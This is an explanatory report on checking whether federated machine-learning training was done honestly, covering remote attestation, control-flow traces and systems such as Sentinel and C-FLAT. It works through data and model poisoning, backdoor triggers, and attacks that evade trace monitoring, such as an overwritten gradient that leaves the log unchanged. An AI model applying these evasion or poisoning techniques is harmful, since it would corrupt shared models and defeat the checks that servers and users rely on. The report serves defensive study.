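# What execution-trace and key-variable monitoring can establish about the honesty of machine-learning training runs

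## Training on remote devices and how it can be corrupted

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the model on examples and correcting the weights after each error. Often one party wants the model and another runs the training. A phone company may have customers' phones do part of the work, or the owner of a cheap sensor may hand the training to a nearby gateway. The party that receives the weights must then rely on the other party's account of how they were produced. Execution-trace and key-variable monitoring is one way to get better evidence. Extra code in the training program reports which steps the program took and how it used its important variables. A protected part of the machine stores these reports, and the receiving party checks them. The machine that trains the model and supplies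 the evidence is called the prover, and the party that checks the evidence is called the verifier.

Much of the interest in such checks comes from federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists next-word prediction on Android phones, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and joint training by hospitals or banks that don't pool their records as uses of this method. Google is now moving away from training on the phone. The same paper describes a production system in which phones upload encrypted data and protected servers do the training. Checking the device matters most where training still runs on remote hardware that the verifier does not control.

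### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle. The program takes a batch, which is a small group of examples, and runs the model on it to get predictions (the forward pass). A loss function turns the gap between the predictions and the correct answers into a single number. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Last, the optimizer moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

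w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here w stands for the weights, b for the batch, ℓ for the loss and ∇ℓ for its gradient. The learning rate η scales the weight update.

For example, a model might have a single weight, w = 2, and predict w × x. Its only training example has x = 3 and a correct answer of 9. The model predicts 6, so the loss, measured as squared error, is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising w would lower the loss. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the new weight is 2 + 0.18 = 2.18. The prediction rises to 6.54 and the loss falls to about 6.05.

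Real training works the same way, with far more weights and steps. *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a tutorial for the widely used training library PyTorch, uses 60,000 images of clothing and a batch size of 64, so one pass over the data (an epoch) takes 938 steps. The model classifies 43.1% of test images correctly after one epoch and 70.3% after ten. Batch size, learning rate and number of epochs are hyperparameters, which a person picks before training starts.

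### One federated round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term federated learning and its standard procedure, federated averaging. In each round the server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current global weights. Each device starts from those weights, runs the training step over its own data for a set number of local epochs, and returns the weights it ends up with. The server averages them, counting each device in proportion to its number of examples:

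w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

where w_k is what device k returned, n_k is its number of examples and n is the total. Then the next round begins. Some systems send back gradients instead of weights. Either way, what comes back is a model update.

Devices take many steps per round to limit communication, which was the main bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with one synchronised step per round. But it also makes the work harder to check. A device with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 local epochs takes 240 steps per round, and the server receives only the result of the last one.

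Let device A be the device in the example above, which returns 2.18. Device B also starts from w = 2, but its single training example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 1. It predicts 2, gets a gradient of 2, and returns 1.98. The server averages the two returned weights to 2.08. Both devices trained correctly, even though they moved the weight in opposite directions.

### Where dishonesty can enter

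Now suppose an attacker controls device A. The attacker can tamper with the data, the settings, the computation or the returned update.

| What the attacker does on device A | A returns | New global weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (honest run) | 2.18 | 2.08 |
| Changes the correct answer from 9 to −9 | 1.10 | 1.54 |
| Changes the learning rate from 0.01 to 1 | 20.00 | 10.99 |
| Reverses the sign of the gradient | 1.82 | 1.90 |
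| Skips training and sends a chosen number | 8.02 | 5.00 |

Changing the answer is data poisoning. The training code runs as written, but the training data are bad, so training produces a bad model. Changing the learning rate, the gradient or the returned number is model poisoning, which corrupts the update itself. In the last row, an attacker who wants an average of 5 and guesses that B will return about 1.98 sends 10 − 1.98 = 8.02.

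*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that model poisoning is the stronger of the two attacks because the update need not resemble anything ordinary training would produce. Bad data can affect the update only through the training step, and averaging then dilutes the effect. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites evidence that wrong labels can do little harm in federated training for this reason. With 100 devices instead of two, A's false answer would shift the average by only about 0.01. An attacker who overwrites the update can offset the averaging by sending a larger number.

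Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at everything, while a targeted attack is meant to change its behaviour only on particular inputs. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might add a small patch to some training images and relabel them, so that the finished model assigns any image with the patch to the attacker's class. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that untargeted attacks, which it calls "availability" attacks, usually show up in ordinary accuracy figures, but a good backdoor does not. NIST also reports that in federated training, untargeted attacks usually require control of a large share of the devices, and most backdoors fade once the compromised devices stop taking part regularly.

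Compromising many devices may be easier than it sounds. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) observes that service providers tend to deploy large numbers of identical devices, so one software flaw can expose them all at once. Few real attacks have been documented, however. NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in practice and lists three cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. None involved federated training; in each, outsiders fed bad samples to a central service that kept learning from new input.

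### Why the server cannot just discard odd updates

The server cannot inspect the training data, which is deliberately kept on the device. It can inspect the updates, and many papers propose rules for ignoring outliers among them. One rule takes the median of each weight instead of the average. Another, Krum, picks the single update closest to its neighbours. These rules assume that honest updates cluster together, which is true if every device has similar data. But real devices hold different data, since a phone holds what one person typed and a hospital's scans come from the patients who live nearby.

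Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that differences between devices' data break the filters even with no attacker present. In their example, five devices hold the value +1 and six hold −1. The true average is about −0.09, but the median is −1, the same value it would have without the five. They also trained a handwritten-digit classifier across 20 honest devices, with some digits much rarer than others. When the devices held similar data, every rule scored above 97%. When their data differed, plain averaging reached 98.75%, while Krum fell to 89.90% and the median to 80.36%. The filtered models had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

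Centered clipping, which limits how far any one update can pull the result, did better, scoring 98.78% on the same test. Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before filtering, so that the filter's inputs are more alike. However, one bad update contaminates its whole group, so in groups of two the share of bad inputs can double.

No refinement of this sort changes the fact that an update contains very little information about how it was produced. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an honest device's update every round, which gives that device's data too much weight. No filter can remove the copy without also removing the original. The table above shows a milder case. With the gradient reversed, A returns 1.82 and B returns 1.98, a gap of 0.16, compared with 0.20 when both are honest. A server that scores rounds by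 how closely the devices agree would therefore rate the corrupted round above the honest one.

### Remote attestation and protected hardware

A digital signature on each update would not help much, because it establishes who sent the update and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the sender did the prescribed training. *SoK* (Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about devices that hand their training to a gateway or a cloud service.

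Remote attestation goes a step further. It is a protocol in which a device proves facts about its software to a remote verifier with a signed report. In the simplest form, which Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, describe as the usual one, it runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, a fresh random number.
2. A trusted component on the prover measures the program by computing a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes.
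3. That component signs the hash and the challenge together with a secret key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the hash with that of the approved program.

The challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old report, and the hash rules out a modified program. Both depend on step 3, because malware that could read the key or rewrite the measuring code could sign the approved program's hash while running something else. So the part that measures has to be separate from the part it measures. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call these the attesting environment and the target environment in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineers' reference description of attestation.

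A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides that separation in hardware, as an isolated part of a processor that the ordinary operating system cannot read or alter. ARM TrustZone, common on small devices, divides the software into a Secure and a Non-Secure world. In the microcontroller version, which Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes describe, ordinary software runs in the Non-Secure world and cannot access the Secure world's memory. It can call secure functions only at fixed entry points, so an attacker cannot jump into the middle of the signing routine and skip the checks that come first. TEEs have known weaknesses, but they protect the key and the measuring code from ordinary malware.

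The hash still covers only the program's code, not what happens while it runs, and this is a big gap for training. Abera and colleagues considered attackers who exploit a memory error to divert a running program, or to change a variable that decides which branch it takes. Training allows an even simpler attack, such as changing the learning rate in memory from 0.01 to 1. Device A then returns 20, but the hash matches and the signature is valid because the code is unchanged.

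### Judging the record instead of the update

One solution is to run all of the training inside the TEE, as Google's new system does on server processors. TEEs on small devices have much less room, so earlier schemes had to cut the training down to fit. Monitoring leaves the training program outside the TEE and puts only a recorder inside it.

Abera and colleagues did this for general embedded software in 2016, with a prototype on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) describes the current form of the protocol. The verifier sends a challenge as before. While the program runs, the protected component records an execution trace, which lists the branches, calls and returns that the program took. The signed report covers the code, the trace and the challenge, and the verifier examines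 the trace as well as the hash. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to federated training in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. Their system, Sentinel, also records how the program used key variables such as the data, the learning rate, the weights and the gradients.

The server can then check how a device trained, rather than judging only its update. Device B's unusual data no longer make it look dishonest, because it ran the same forward pass, backward pass and optimizer step as the other devices. If a device skipped training, those steps are missing from its trace, and a learning rate of 1 differs from the value the server prescribed. The false answer of −9 is harder to detect. If the attacker changed the answer before the program loaded the data, device A's program runs the usual steps with the usual settings,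 and its trace can match that of an honest run.

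## Stating what an honest run must satisfy, and against whom

Whether device A was honest when it trained on the false answer depends on what "honest" means. A verifier that only cares whether the program ran properly can accept the update, but one that cares about the data can't. So the verifier has to write down what the run must satisfy before choosing what to monitor. It also has to decide who might be cheating, since a check that catches malware may not work against the device's owner.

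An early survey, *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022), points out that different parties need different things checked. The server needs to verify that devices followed the procedure and have the resources they claim. Data owners need to know that the server protects their privacy, and outside auditors need records they can review later. Monitoring the training program mainly meets the server's needs.

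### The links in the claim

For the server, an honest run must satisfy seven conditions, and device A can violate any one of them while satisfying the other six. In the table below, except where noted, the server sends a weight of 2 and asks for one step at a learning rate of 0.01. An honest A would return 2.18.

| Link | What must hold | How device A could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised task and round | The server asked this device to train in this round | Sends an update in a round it was not picked for |
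| Starting weights | Training began from the weights the server sent | Starts from an old weight of 1.9 and returns about 2.10 |
| Genuine data | The examples are what the device really collected | Changes the answer from 9 to −9 and returns 1.10 |
| Procedure and settings | The program used the prescribed routines and hyperparameters | Uses a learning rate of 1 and returns 20 |
| Completed work | The program took all the steps it had to take | Takes one step instead of two and returns 2.18, not 2.33 |
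| Returned update | The update is the result of that work | Trains to 2.18 but sends 8.02 |
| Freshness | The work and the evidence belong to this round | Sends 2.18 and its old evidence again in the next round |

The list follows the delegated-transition model of Alkharsh and colleagues, who built it for a harder case in which a sensor's owner hands some or all of the training to another machine, the executor, and the result still counts as the owner's contribution. The owner first issues a task commitment that names the owner, the round, the authorised data, the current state of the model, the permitted procedure and the chosen executors, and records the owner's authorisation. The executor returns a result with evidence, a verifier checks both against the commitment, and the server decides whether to use the update. Alkharsh and colleagues check nine conditions: the seven links, which machine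 did the work, and whether a failed check affects what the server accepts.

Their condition on the data is weaker than the one in the table. It requires only that the executor used the data the owner authorised, and a dishonest owner can authorise poisoned data. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (Lee, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same weakness in systems that prove the training computation, since someone can still corrupt the data before training starts. It addresses this by extending the proofs back to the device that produced the data.

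What counts as "completed work" also depends on how much freedom the procedure gives the device. If the server allows up to 20 epochs and tells devices to stop once the loss levels off, a device that stops after 12 may be honest. Alkharsh and colleagues therefore judge the work against a written policy, because without one the verifier cannot tell a permitted shortcut from cheating. The policy can permit random sampling, approximate arithmetic or early stopping, and the evidence may then show compliance exactly, with some probability, or within a tolerance.

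The returned update can include more than the weights, since federated averaging also needs each device's number of examples. If A trains honestly on its one example but claims to have nine, the new global weight is 2.16 instead of 2.08. The claim has to cover that number too. (Sentinel's server gives every accepted update equal weight, so a false count would gain A nothing there.)

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes put much of this into one definition for SLAPP, their system for proving that small devices ran a given function. If the verifier accepts a proof, then:

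- the function ran from start to finish, without interruption, between the verifier's request and the device's reply;
- it used the input that the verifier sent, such as the global weights and the learning rate;
- it started from stored data that nobody had changed since the last approved run; and
- the output is the direct result of that run.

The definition also requires that the verifier learn nothing about the stored data beyond what the output reveals.

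Evidence for separate links adds up only if it all concerns the same run. A valid trace from round 7 and a valid challenge from round 8 prove very little together. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) deals with this by tying each submission and each part of a proof to its context, so that nobody can reuse them in another round or session. In Sentinel, the TEE signs one hash over four items:

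σ = Sign(H(CF, CV, δ, ch))

Here CF is the execution trace, CV the record of key variables, δ the update and ch the challenge for the round. An attacker who swaps any of the four after signing invalidates the signature. The signature alone shows only that the four were together when the TEE signed them. Evidence that the run produced the update still has to come from the trace and the variable record.

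### How many links existing systems cover

Few systems cover the whole chain. Alkharsh and colleagues audited 29 systems in which another machine does some or all of the owner's training. By their coding, ten let the outcome of a check decide whether the server uses an update, and five tie the update to the current round or model. Only three fully support the claim that the executor did the prescribed work.

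WW-FL is the only system with full support on all three counts. Its clients split their data into secret shares and send them to a group of servers, which train on the shares jointly. The clients have to trust that the servers won't all collude, and nobody has measured whether a small device can handle its part of the protocol. Other systems cover some links but not the adjacent ones. FedLesScan discards updates that are too old but doesn't check the training behind them. VerifyVFL lets data owners check outsourced gradients and reject bad ones, but its proof doesn't tie a gradient to the current round.

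These counts are weak evidence about the wider field. Many of the 29 systems had other aims, such as saving time or protecting privacy, and the publications on 11 of them don't give enough detail to judge whether anyone checks the work.

Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, looked at 13 systems built specifically to supply evidence. These use either TEEs or zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct that do not reveal its private inputs. (A further survey, by Korneev and Ramon (2025), *A Survey on Verifiable Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, compares protocols for joint training between organisations.) Rizzini and colleagues sort the evidence about a device into four claims:

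| Claim | Meaning | Systems out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The update belongs to a dataset the device registered earlier | 2 |
| Training correctness | The prescribed training on that dataset produced the update | 6 |
| Admissibility | The update stays within set limits, such as a maximum size | 5 |
| Uniqueness | Nobody can reuse the evidence in another round | 1 |

By comparison, ten of the 13 provide evidence that the server combined the updates correctly, which takes much less computation than training. The count for uniqueness looks too low, because Sentinel's report contains a fresh challenge and Rizzini and colleagues themselves say it makes duplicates detectable.

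The claims do not imply one another. A device can pass an admissibility check without training at all. For example, if the server accepts any weight within 0.5 of the global one, A can send 1.6 without computing anything. Training correctness means little without data binding, because the device could have run the right procedure on made-up data. Training correctness and data binding together still don't rule out poisoning, since a device can register bad data and then train on it correctly.

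Rizzini and colleagues describe Sentinel inconsistently. Their comparison table rates it as fully providing verifiable training and as not providing verifiable data use, but their text lists it among the systems that verify a proxy for training, because the training runs outside the TEE. The second description is more useful, because a recorder's report supports training correctness only to the extent that what it recorded determines the update.

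### A fresh tag on stale work

Alkharsh and colleagues also ran an experiment showing that a message can be authentic even when the computation behind it is not honest. The task was to recognise 12 kinds of activity from wearable motion-sensor data held on a Raspberry Pi. The Pi kept the labels and the first and last layers of a small neural network, while a workstation ran the layers in between. The workstation tagged each reply with an HMAC, a short code computed from the message and a secret key that the two machines share. The HMAC covered the result, task, round, batch, model state, a sequence number and a fresh random number.

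The researchers first simulated an attacker without the key who altered messages, replayed old ones or attached them to the wrong context. The tag check rejected all 24 attempts. They then made the workstation, which held the key, do only part of the work, reuse old results, reverse the sign of the gradient or substitute a different result. All 180 of these replies passed because the workstation could make a valid tag for any reply.

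That outcome follows from how an HMAC works. The tags were fresh and identified the right round and model state, but the results inside them could still be stale. A challenge in a signed report has the same limit. It shows that the device made the report recently, but the verifier needs other evidence that the device also did the work recently.

Saving computation is another motive for cheating, separate from poisoning. In the experiment, reusing old results cut the workstation's computing time by a median of 56.4%. Alkharsh and colleagues mention paying only for verified work as one deterrent, but this assumes an executor that weighs costs against payment, and an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may not care about the fee. The study used one small model and did not test TEEs or zero-knowledge proofs, so it does not show how well those close the gap.

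Asking for more evidence can expose private data. In a second experiment, Alkharsh and colleagues trained a model to predict heart rate from encrypted inputs, but gave the executor the prediction errors unencrypted. The weights started at zero, so the first prediction was zero and each error was the true heart rate with a minus sign. The executor recovered the heart rates almost exactly. Even in the activity experiment, where the labels never left the Pi, a simple classifier could infer the activity from the gradients that the workstation saw, with a balanced accuracy of 92% against 8% for guessing. A verifier that demanded every error or gradient as proof of honest training would collect the same kind of information, so the claim should also specify what the verifier may see.

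### Who might be cheating

Zhang and colleagues designed Sentinel for an honest owner whose device has been attacked remotely. Their example is military equipment in the field, compromised through a software flaw. They trust the server, the TEE, the hardware, the inserted reporting code and the privileged code that controls which memory each program may use. On a Raspberry Pi running an ordinary operating system, that privileged code is part of the kernel. Malware that takes over the kernel is therefore outside the threat model, even if the TEE stays intact.

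SLAPP assumes a stronger attacker in this respect. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes let the attacker read, change or erase any code and data that the hardware does not protect. The attacker also controls the network and knows exactly how the defence works. But they assume the training function has no bug that an attacker could exploit while it runs, and they leave the verifier to check for such bugs beforehand. Sentinel is meant to catch that kind of exploit, so neither system's threat model includes the other's.

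A dishonest owner is harder to guard against, because someone with the device in hand can replace the operating system, put a false scene in front of the camera, or open the case and interfere with the chip. SLAPP excludes invasive hardware attacks. Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel doesn't directly defend against physical attacks. They say odd execution patterns might reveal some of them, but they did not test this.

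The last case is a provider who controls the whole machine, such as a cloud company. *ExclaveFL* (2024) considers a similar setting, where organisations train a shared model for commercial gain, each on its own computers and proprietary data. Here the verifier may not want to trust anything on the prover's side. Replay fits this case better because the verifier re-runs part of the training and compares the results. In one scheme that Rizzini and colleagues describe, which needs no TEE on the device, the server repeats randomly chosen epochs and rejects the update if its own result differs.

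Replay relies on different assumptions. *OPFL* (2026), an audit scheme for federated training, requires each device to commit to its evidence before it learns which parts the auditors will check. Otherwise, a device could do only those parts honestly. The scheme also relies on a committee of verifiers to follow its protocol, and it leaves data poisoning to other defences.

The table compares the designers' assumptions. "Included" means that the threat model covers the attacker, not that the design has stopped one in a test.

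| Attacker | Sentinel | SLAPP | Replay and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote malware in the training program | Included | Included, if the training function has no exploitable bug | Included |
| Full control of ordinary software | Only if the reporting code and memory protection stay intact | Included, with the same condition | Included |
| Dishonest owner with the device in hand | Physical attacks excluded | Invasive hardware attacks excluded | Included for the computation, but not for false data |
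| Provider who controls the whole machine | Excluded | Excluded if the provider can tamper with the hardware | Included for the computation, if the provider commits before the checks are chosen |

### Three test cases

Three attacks make good test cases because they enter the run at different points. Each has a version in which device A returns the same update:

- **Swapped optimizer:** malware diverts the program to a malicious optimizer routine, which moves the weight in the wrong direction, from 2 to 1.82.
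- **Overwritten gradient:** the program follows its normal path, but malware changes the gradient in memory from −18 to 18 just before the optimizer uses it, and A returns 1.82.
- **Relabelled training images:** someone changes the labels before the program loads the data, just as changing A's correct answer from 9 to 3 makes an otherwise honest run return 1.82.

The server receives 1.82 each time, so only the record of the run could let it tell the attacks apart.

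## Recording the execution path and comparing it with the program

If malware swaps device A's optimizer, the update may look ordinary, but the execution trace includes a routine that should not be there. Control-flow attestation is remote attestation of such traces. To check a trace, the verifier first needs a description of the paths the program permits.

### The program as a graph

The usual description is a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of code that runs from top to bottom without a jump, and each edge is a possible move from one block to another. Here is a simplified version of device A's training program:

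```
train(w, data, steps, rate):
 1   i = 0
 2   while i < steps:
 3       batch = load(data, i)
 4       loss  = forward(w, batch)
 5       grad  = backward(loss)
 6       w     = optimizer.step(w, grad, rate)
 7       i     = i + 1
 8   return w
```

Treating each line as a node gives this graph:

| Line | Permitted moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | On to line 2 |
| 2 | To line 3 if steps remain, otherwise to line 8 |
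| 3 | Into `load` and back, then line 4 |
| 4 | Into `forward` and back, then line 5 |
| 5 | Into `backward` and back, then line 6 |
| 6 | Into `descend`, the prescribed optimizer routine, and back, then line 7 |
| 7 | Back to line 2 |
| 8 | Back to the code that called `train` |

Line 2 is a conditional branch, so its direction depends on a value. Lines 3 to 5 are direct calls, each of which always goes to the same routine because its destination is part of the code. Line 6 is an indirect call, which means the program reads the routine's address from memory while it runs. This lets the same loop work with any optimizer. A return also uses an address in memory, which the program stored there when it made the call. Indirect calls and returns are attractive targets because an attacker who can write to memory can divert them without changing any code.

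The verifier must also check that each function returns to the place that called it. Suppose the program calls `forward` both in training and in an evaluation routine that measures accuracy. The graph then has an edge from `forward` back to each. An attacker could make a training call return to the evaluation routine, which would skip the backward pass while using only edges in the graph. Abera and colleagues prevent this in C-FLAT by matching each return with its call. Many later verifiers instead keep a simulated call stack, adding the expected return address at each call and removing it at the matching return.

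The graph may be too permissive. *SoK: Runtime Integrity* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) notes that there is no general way to compute the exact graph of a complex program. Practical tools use an approximation that includes some moves the program would never make. At line 6, for example, a tool might find only that the call reaches some optimizer routine, and would then have to permit every optimizer routine.

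### Hashes, compact traces and full logs

C-FLAT records the path as a running hash. Each time the program leaves a block, the recorder combines that block's identifier N_i with the previous hash:

H_i = H(H_(i−1), N_i)

The hash starts from zero and has the same length however long the path is. Two different paths almost certainly produce different hashes. The verifier computes the hashes of permitted paths in advance and looks up the one it receives.

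Loops would make that list very long, since a run of 240 steps and a run of 239 would give different hashes. C-FLAT therefore hashes each loop separately. The recorder starts a new hash when the program enters a loop, and stores the hash of each distinct path through the loop with the number of times the program took it. The 240 training steps of an honest run become one hash and a count of 240. *ENOLA* (2025) gives a sample report, (H₁, ⟨H₂, 5⟩, ⟨H₃, 4⟩), in which H₁ is the hash of a path outside any loop, and H₂ and H₃ are the hashes of two paths through the same loop, which ran five times and four times. The counts do not give the order of the nine iterations.

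Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on the controller of a medical syringe pump, a program of 13,000 instructions whose graph has 332 edges. In one attack, they chained fragments of the existing code to move the syringe when nobody had requested it. The resulting hash matched no permitted path, so the verifier could detect the attack.

A verifier cannot work backwards from a hash to the path. If the hash is not on the list, the verifier has to try paths until one matches, and 20 two-way branches in a row already allow about a million paths. Finding an illegal path is harder still because the graph does not contain it. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) points out that a bad hash shows the run was invalid but not what happened in it.

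OAT, a later system by Sun, Feng and colleagues (2018), records just enough to reconstruct the execution path. It records one bit for each conditional branch and the destination address for each indirect call or jump. It leaves out direct calls, which have only one possible destination, and combines all return addresses into a single hash. Returns are so frequent that hashing them made the trace 97% smaller.

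The verifier then performs an abstract execution. It follows the graph from the start without calculating any of the program's data, and whenever the graph offers a choice it takes the next item from the trace. Along the way it keeps a simulated call stack and computes its own hash of the returns. Sun and colleagues count any of the following as a violation:

- an address in the trace is not a permitted destination;
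- the next item is of the wrong kind, such as a branch bit where the graph has an indirect call;
- the verifier's hash of the returns differs from the reported one.

The other option is a full log that lists every destination. Lengert and colleagues report that most recent systems send one. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) compares what a verifier can learn from each format. The table applies that comparison to the training loop.

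| Format | Record of 240 honest steps | What the verifier learns if a return goes to the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| C-FLAT's hashes | One hash for the code outside the loop, and one for the loop with a count of 240 | The path was not a permitted one |
| OAT's compact trace | 241 bits, 240 addresses and one hash | At least one return went wrong, but not which |
| Full log | About 2,160 entries before compression | Which return went wrong, and where it went |

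With OAT's format, one bad return also casts doubt on the rest of the trace, because the verifier can no longer tell which code produced it. A full log avoids this problem and can help the owner repair the device. Caulfield and colleagues' tool SABRE starts from the corrupted address in a full log, finds the instruction that corrupted it, and generates a patch for two common kinds of memory error.

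Designers have found ways to shorten full logs without losing information. A recorder can write a simple loop once, with a count of its repetitions. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* describes SpecCFA, in which the verifier predicts stretches of path that are likely to recur and gives each one a short identifier. This would suit training well because the program follows the same path at every step. Yadav (2026), in *Whole-Program and Non-Bare-Metal Control-Flow Attestation*, numbers every loop-free path through a function, so the log needs only the function's name and the path's number.

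The record's usefulness also depends on how much of the program it covers. OAT records only the operations that a programmer has marked, and Yadav warns that a verifier can miss attacks on the unmarked parts. If recording starts at line 1 of `train`, the log contains nothing about the code that read and decoded the images beforehand. Most of these systems depend on instrumentation, so they can record only what the added code reports. *LO-FAT* (Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2017) avoids instrumentation by building the recorder into the processor, but that requires custom hardware.

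### One round of Sentinel

Alsulaimawi (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning with Control-Flow Attestation*, proposed checking federated training at a few predefined points against an expected sequence. Sentinel records the moves between such points as well. Before the first round, the party that runs the server adds reporting code to the training program and prepares the expected graph, CF*. A round then goes as follows:

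1. The server sends each device the global weights and the round's challenge, ch, also known as a nonce.
2. The device copies the weights into its local model. The dataset and the hyperparameters are read-only from this point.
3. The device trains. As the program loads a batch, runs the forward and backward passes and calls the optimizer, the added code reports these steps to the recorder in the TEE. It does so through Secure Monitor Calls, the instruction that switches an ARM processor into the Secure world.
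4. The recorder stores the execution trace, CF, and the record of key variables, CV, in protected memory.
5. When local training ends, the TEE signs both records, the update δ and the challenge with its secret key, sk: σ = Sign_sk(H(CF, CV, δ, ch)).
6. The device sends σ, CF, CV and δ to the server.
7. The server checks the signature and the challenge. It then goes through CF alongside CF*, checking each branch, call destination and return point, and stops at the first mismatch. It checks CV separately.
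8. If every check passes, the server includes the update in the average. Otherwise it excludes the update from that round.

Unlike C-FLAT's hash, the hash in step 5 only seals the report, and the server also receives the trace itself. A device gains nothing by withholding its report, because the server accepts no update without one, but the server then has no record of what went wrong. Ammar and colleagues reserve "auditing" for systems that guarantee delivery of the log even from a compromised device.

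Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for logging explicit jumps and returns instead of hashing them. First, one server has to quickly check all the reports from many devices, each of which trains for only a few epochs. An explicit log lets the server compare entries directly instead of reconstructing a chain of hashes. Second, they argue that training is regular enough to make a full log practical. The program repeats the same forward pass, backward pass and optimizer step, and returns occur mainly at the ends of epochs and other key points.

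That last claim makes sense for the training script but not for the machine code underneath, where every layer involves many calls and returns. Zhang and colleagues put the reporting code in the interpreter that runs the script on their Raspberry Pi boards, so the log probably records the script's own calls and branches but not the compiled routines that do the arithmetic.

The argument from regularity is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues contrast training with ordinary embedded controllers, where they say frequent interrupts and callbacks make hashes useful. Hashes do save space there, but they are also hardest to check when a program is unpredictable. In a regular program, an honest run can take few paths. If the server prescribes exactly 240 steps and the program has no other branches, an honest run can take only one path, and the server can compute its hash in advance. A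 full log is more useful when honest runs differ, for instance because devices hold different numbers of examples, or when the operator wants to know where a run went wrong.

### The swapped optimizer

Suppose the training program also contains a routine called `ascend`, written for another purpose. It takes the same inputs as `descend` but moves the weight in the opposite direction. Malware changes the address that line 6 reads, so the call goes to `ascend`. The table shows the logs for a single training step.

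| Line | Honest log | Log after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Enter the loop | Enter the loop |
| 3 | Call `load`, return to line 3 | Call `load`, return to line 3 |
| 4 | Call `forward`, return to line 4 | Call `forward`, return to line 4 |
| 5 | Call `backward`, return to line 5 | Call `backward`, return to line 5 |
| 6 | Call `descend`, return to line 6 | **Call `ascend`**, return to line 6 |
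| 2 | Leave the loop | Leave the loop |
| 8 | Return from `train` | Return from `train` |
| Returned weight | 2.18 | 1.82 |

The server reaches line 6, finds a call to `ascend` where the graph permits only `descend`, and rejects the update. The other formats would also expose the swap, because C-FLAT's hash for the loop would not match any expected value and OAT's trace would contain the address of `ascend`.

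This works only if the expected graph is precise enough. If the server used a tool that permitted any optimizer routine at line 6, the diverted log would pass. Ammar and colleagues define control-flow hijacking as an attack that uses moves missing from the program's true graph, and a data-only attack as one that uses moves the graph contains. A loose approximation of that graph can therefore make a hijack look like a permitted run. Sentinel's server is well placed to avoid this because its operator chose the optimizer and can permit only that routine.

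The recording has to be just as precise inside the optimizer. If `descend` had a built-in option to reverse its direction, controlled by a flag in memory, malware could set the flag and get 1.82 from a call to the correct routine. The log would differ only if the routine tested the flag with a branch and the recorder covered that branch.

### Attacks that leave the path unchanged

An attacker can get the same 1.82 without diverting the program. In the overwritten-gradient case, malware changes the gradient from −18 to 18 between lines 5 and 6. The program then calls `descend` as usual, and the log matches the log of an honest run entry for entry.

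Abera and colleagues put such attacks outside C-FLAT's scope. Their example is a program that reads data from a stored memory address and sends it over the network. If an attacker changes the address to that of a private key, the program sends the key but takes the same steps. Dessouky and colleagues state the same limit for LO-FAT, so moving the recorder into hardware does not remove it.

Some data-only attacks do show up in the path. Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues (2019) explain in *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* that an attack shows up there only if it affects the program's flow, directly or indirectly. They distinguish values the program uses to choose a branch from values it uses only in calculations. Changing the latter leaves no trace in the path unless the attack has some side effect.

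The syringe pump provides two examples of the first kind. The dose determines how many times a loop runs, so when Abera and colleagues changed the dose in memory, the loop count that C-FLAT recorded also changed. In another attack, they altered the table that the program uses to interpret its keypad, which made it behave as if someone had pressed a key. The verifier could tell from the number of passes through the table which key the program had registered. But the program permits that path, so the verifier could recognise the attack only if it knew from outside information that nobody had pressed the key.

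In the training program, the number of steps corresponds to the dose. Most of the other values are used only in calculations, as the table shows for a run that should take one step.

| What the attacker changes | Log | A returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (honest run) | Honest log | 2.18 |
| Number of steps, from 1 to 0 | Leaves the loop at the first check | 2.00 |
| Correct answer, from 9 to 3 | Identical to the honest log | 1.82 |
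| Gradient, from −18 to 18 | Identical to the honest log | 1.82 |
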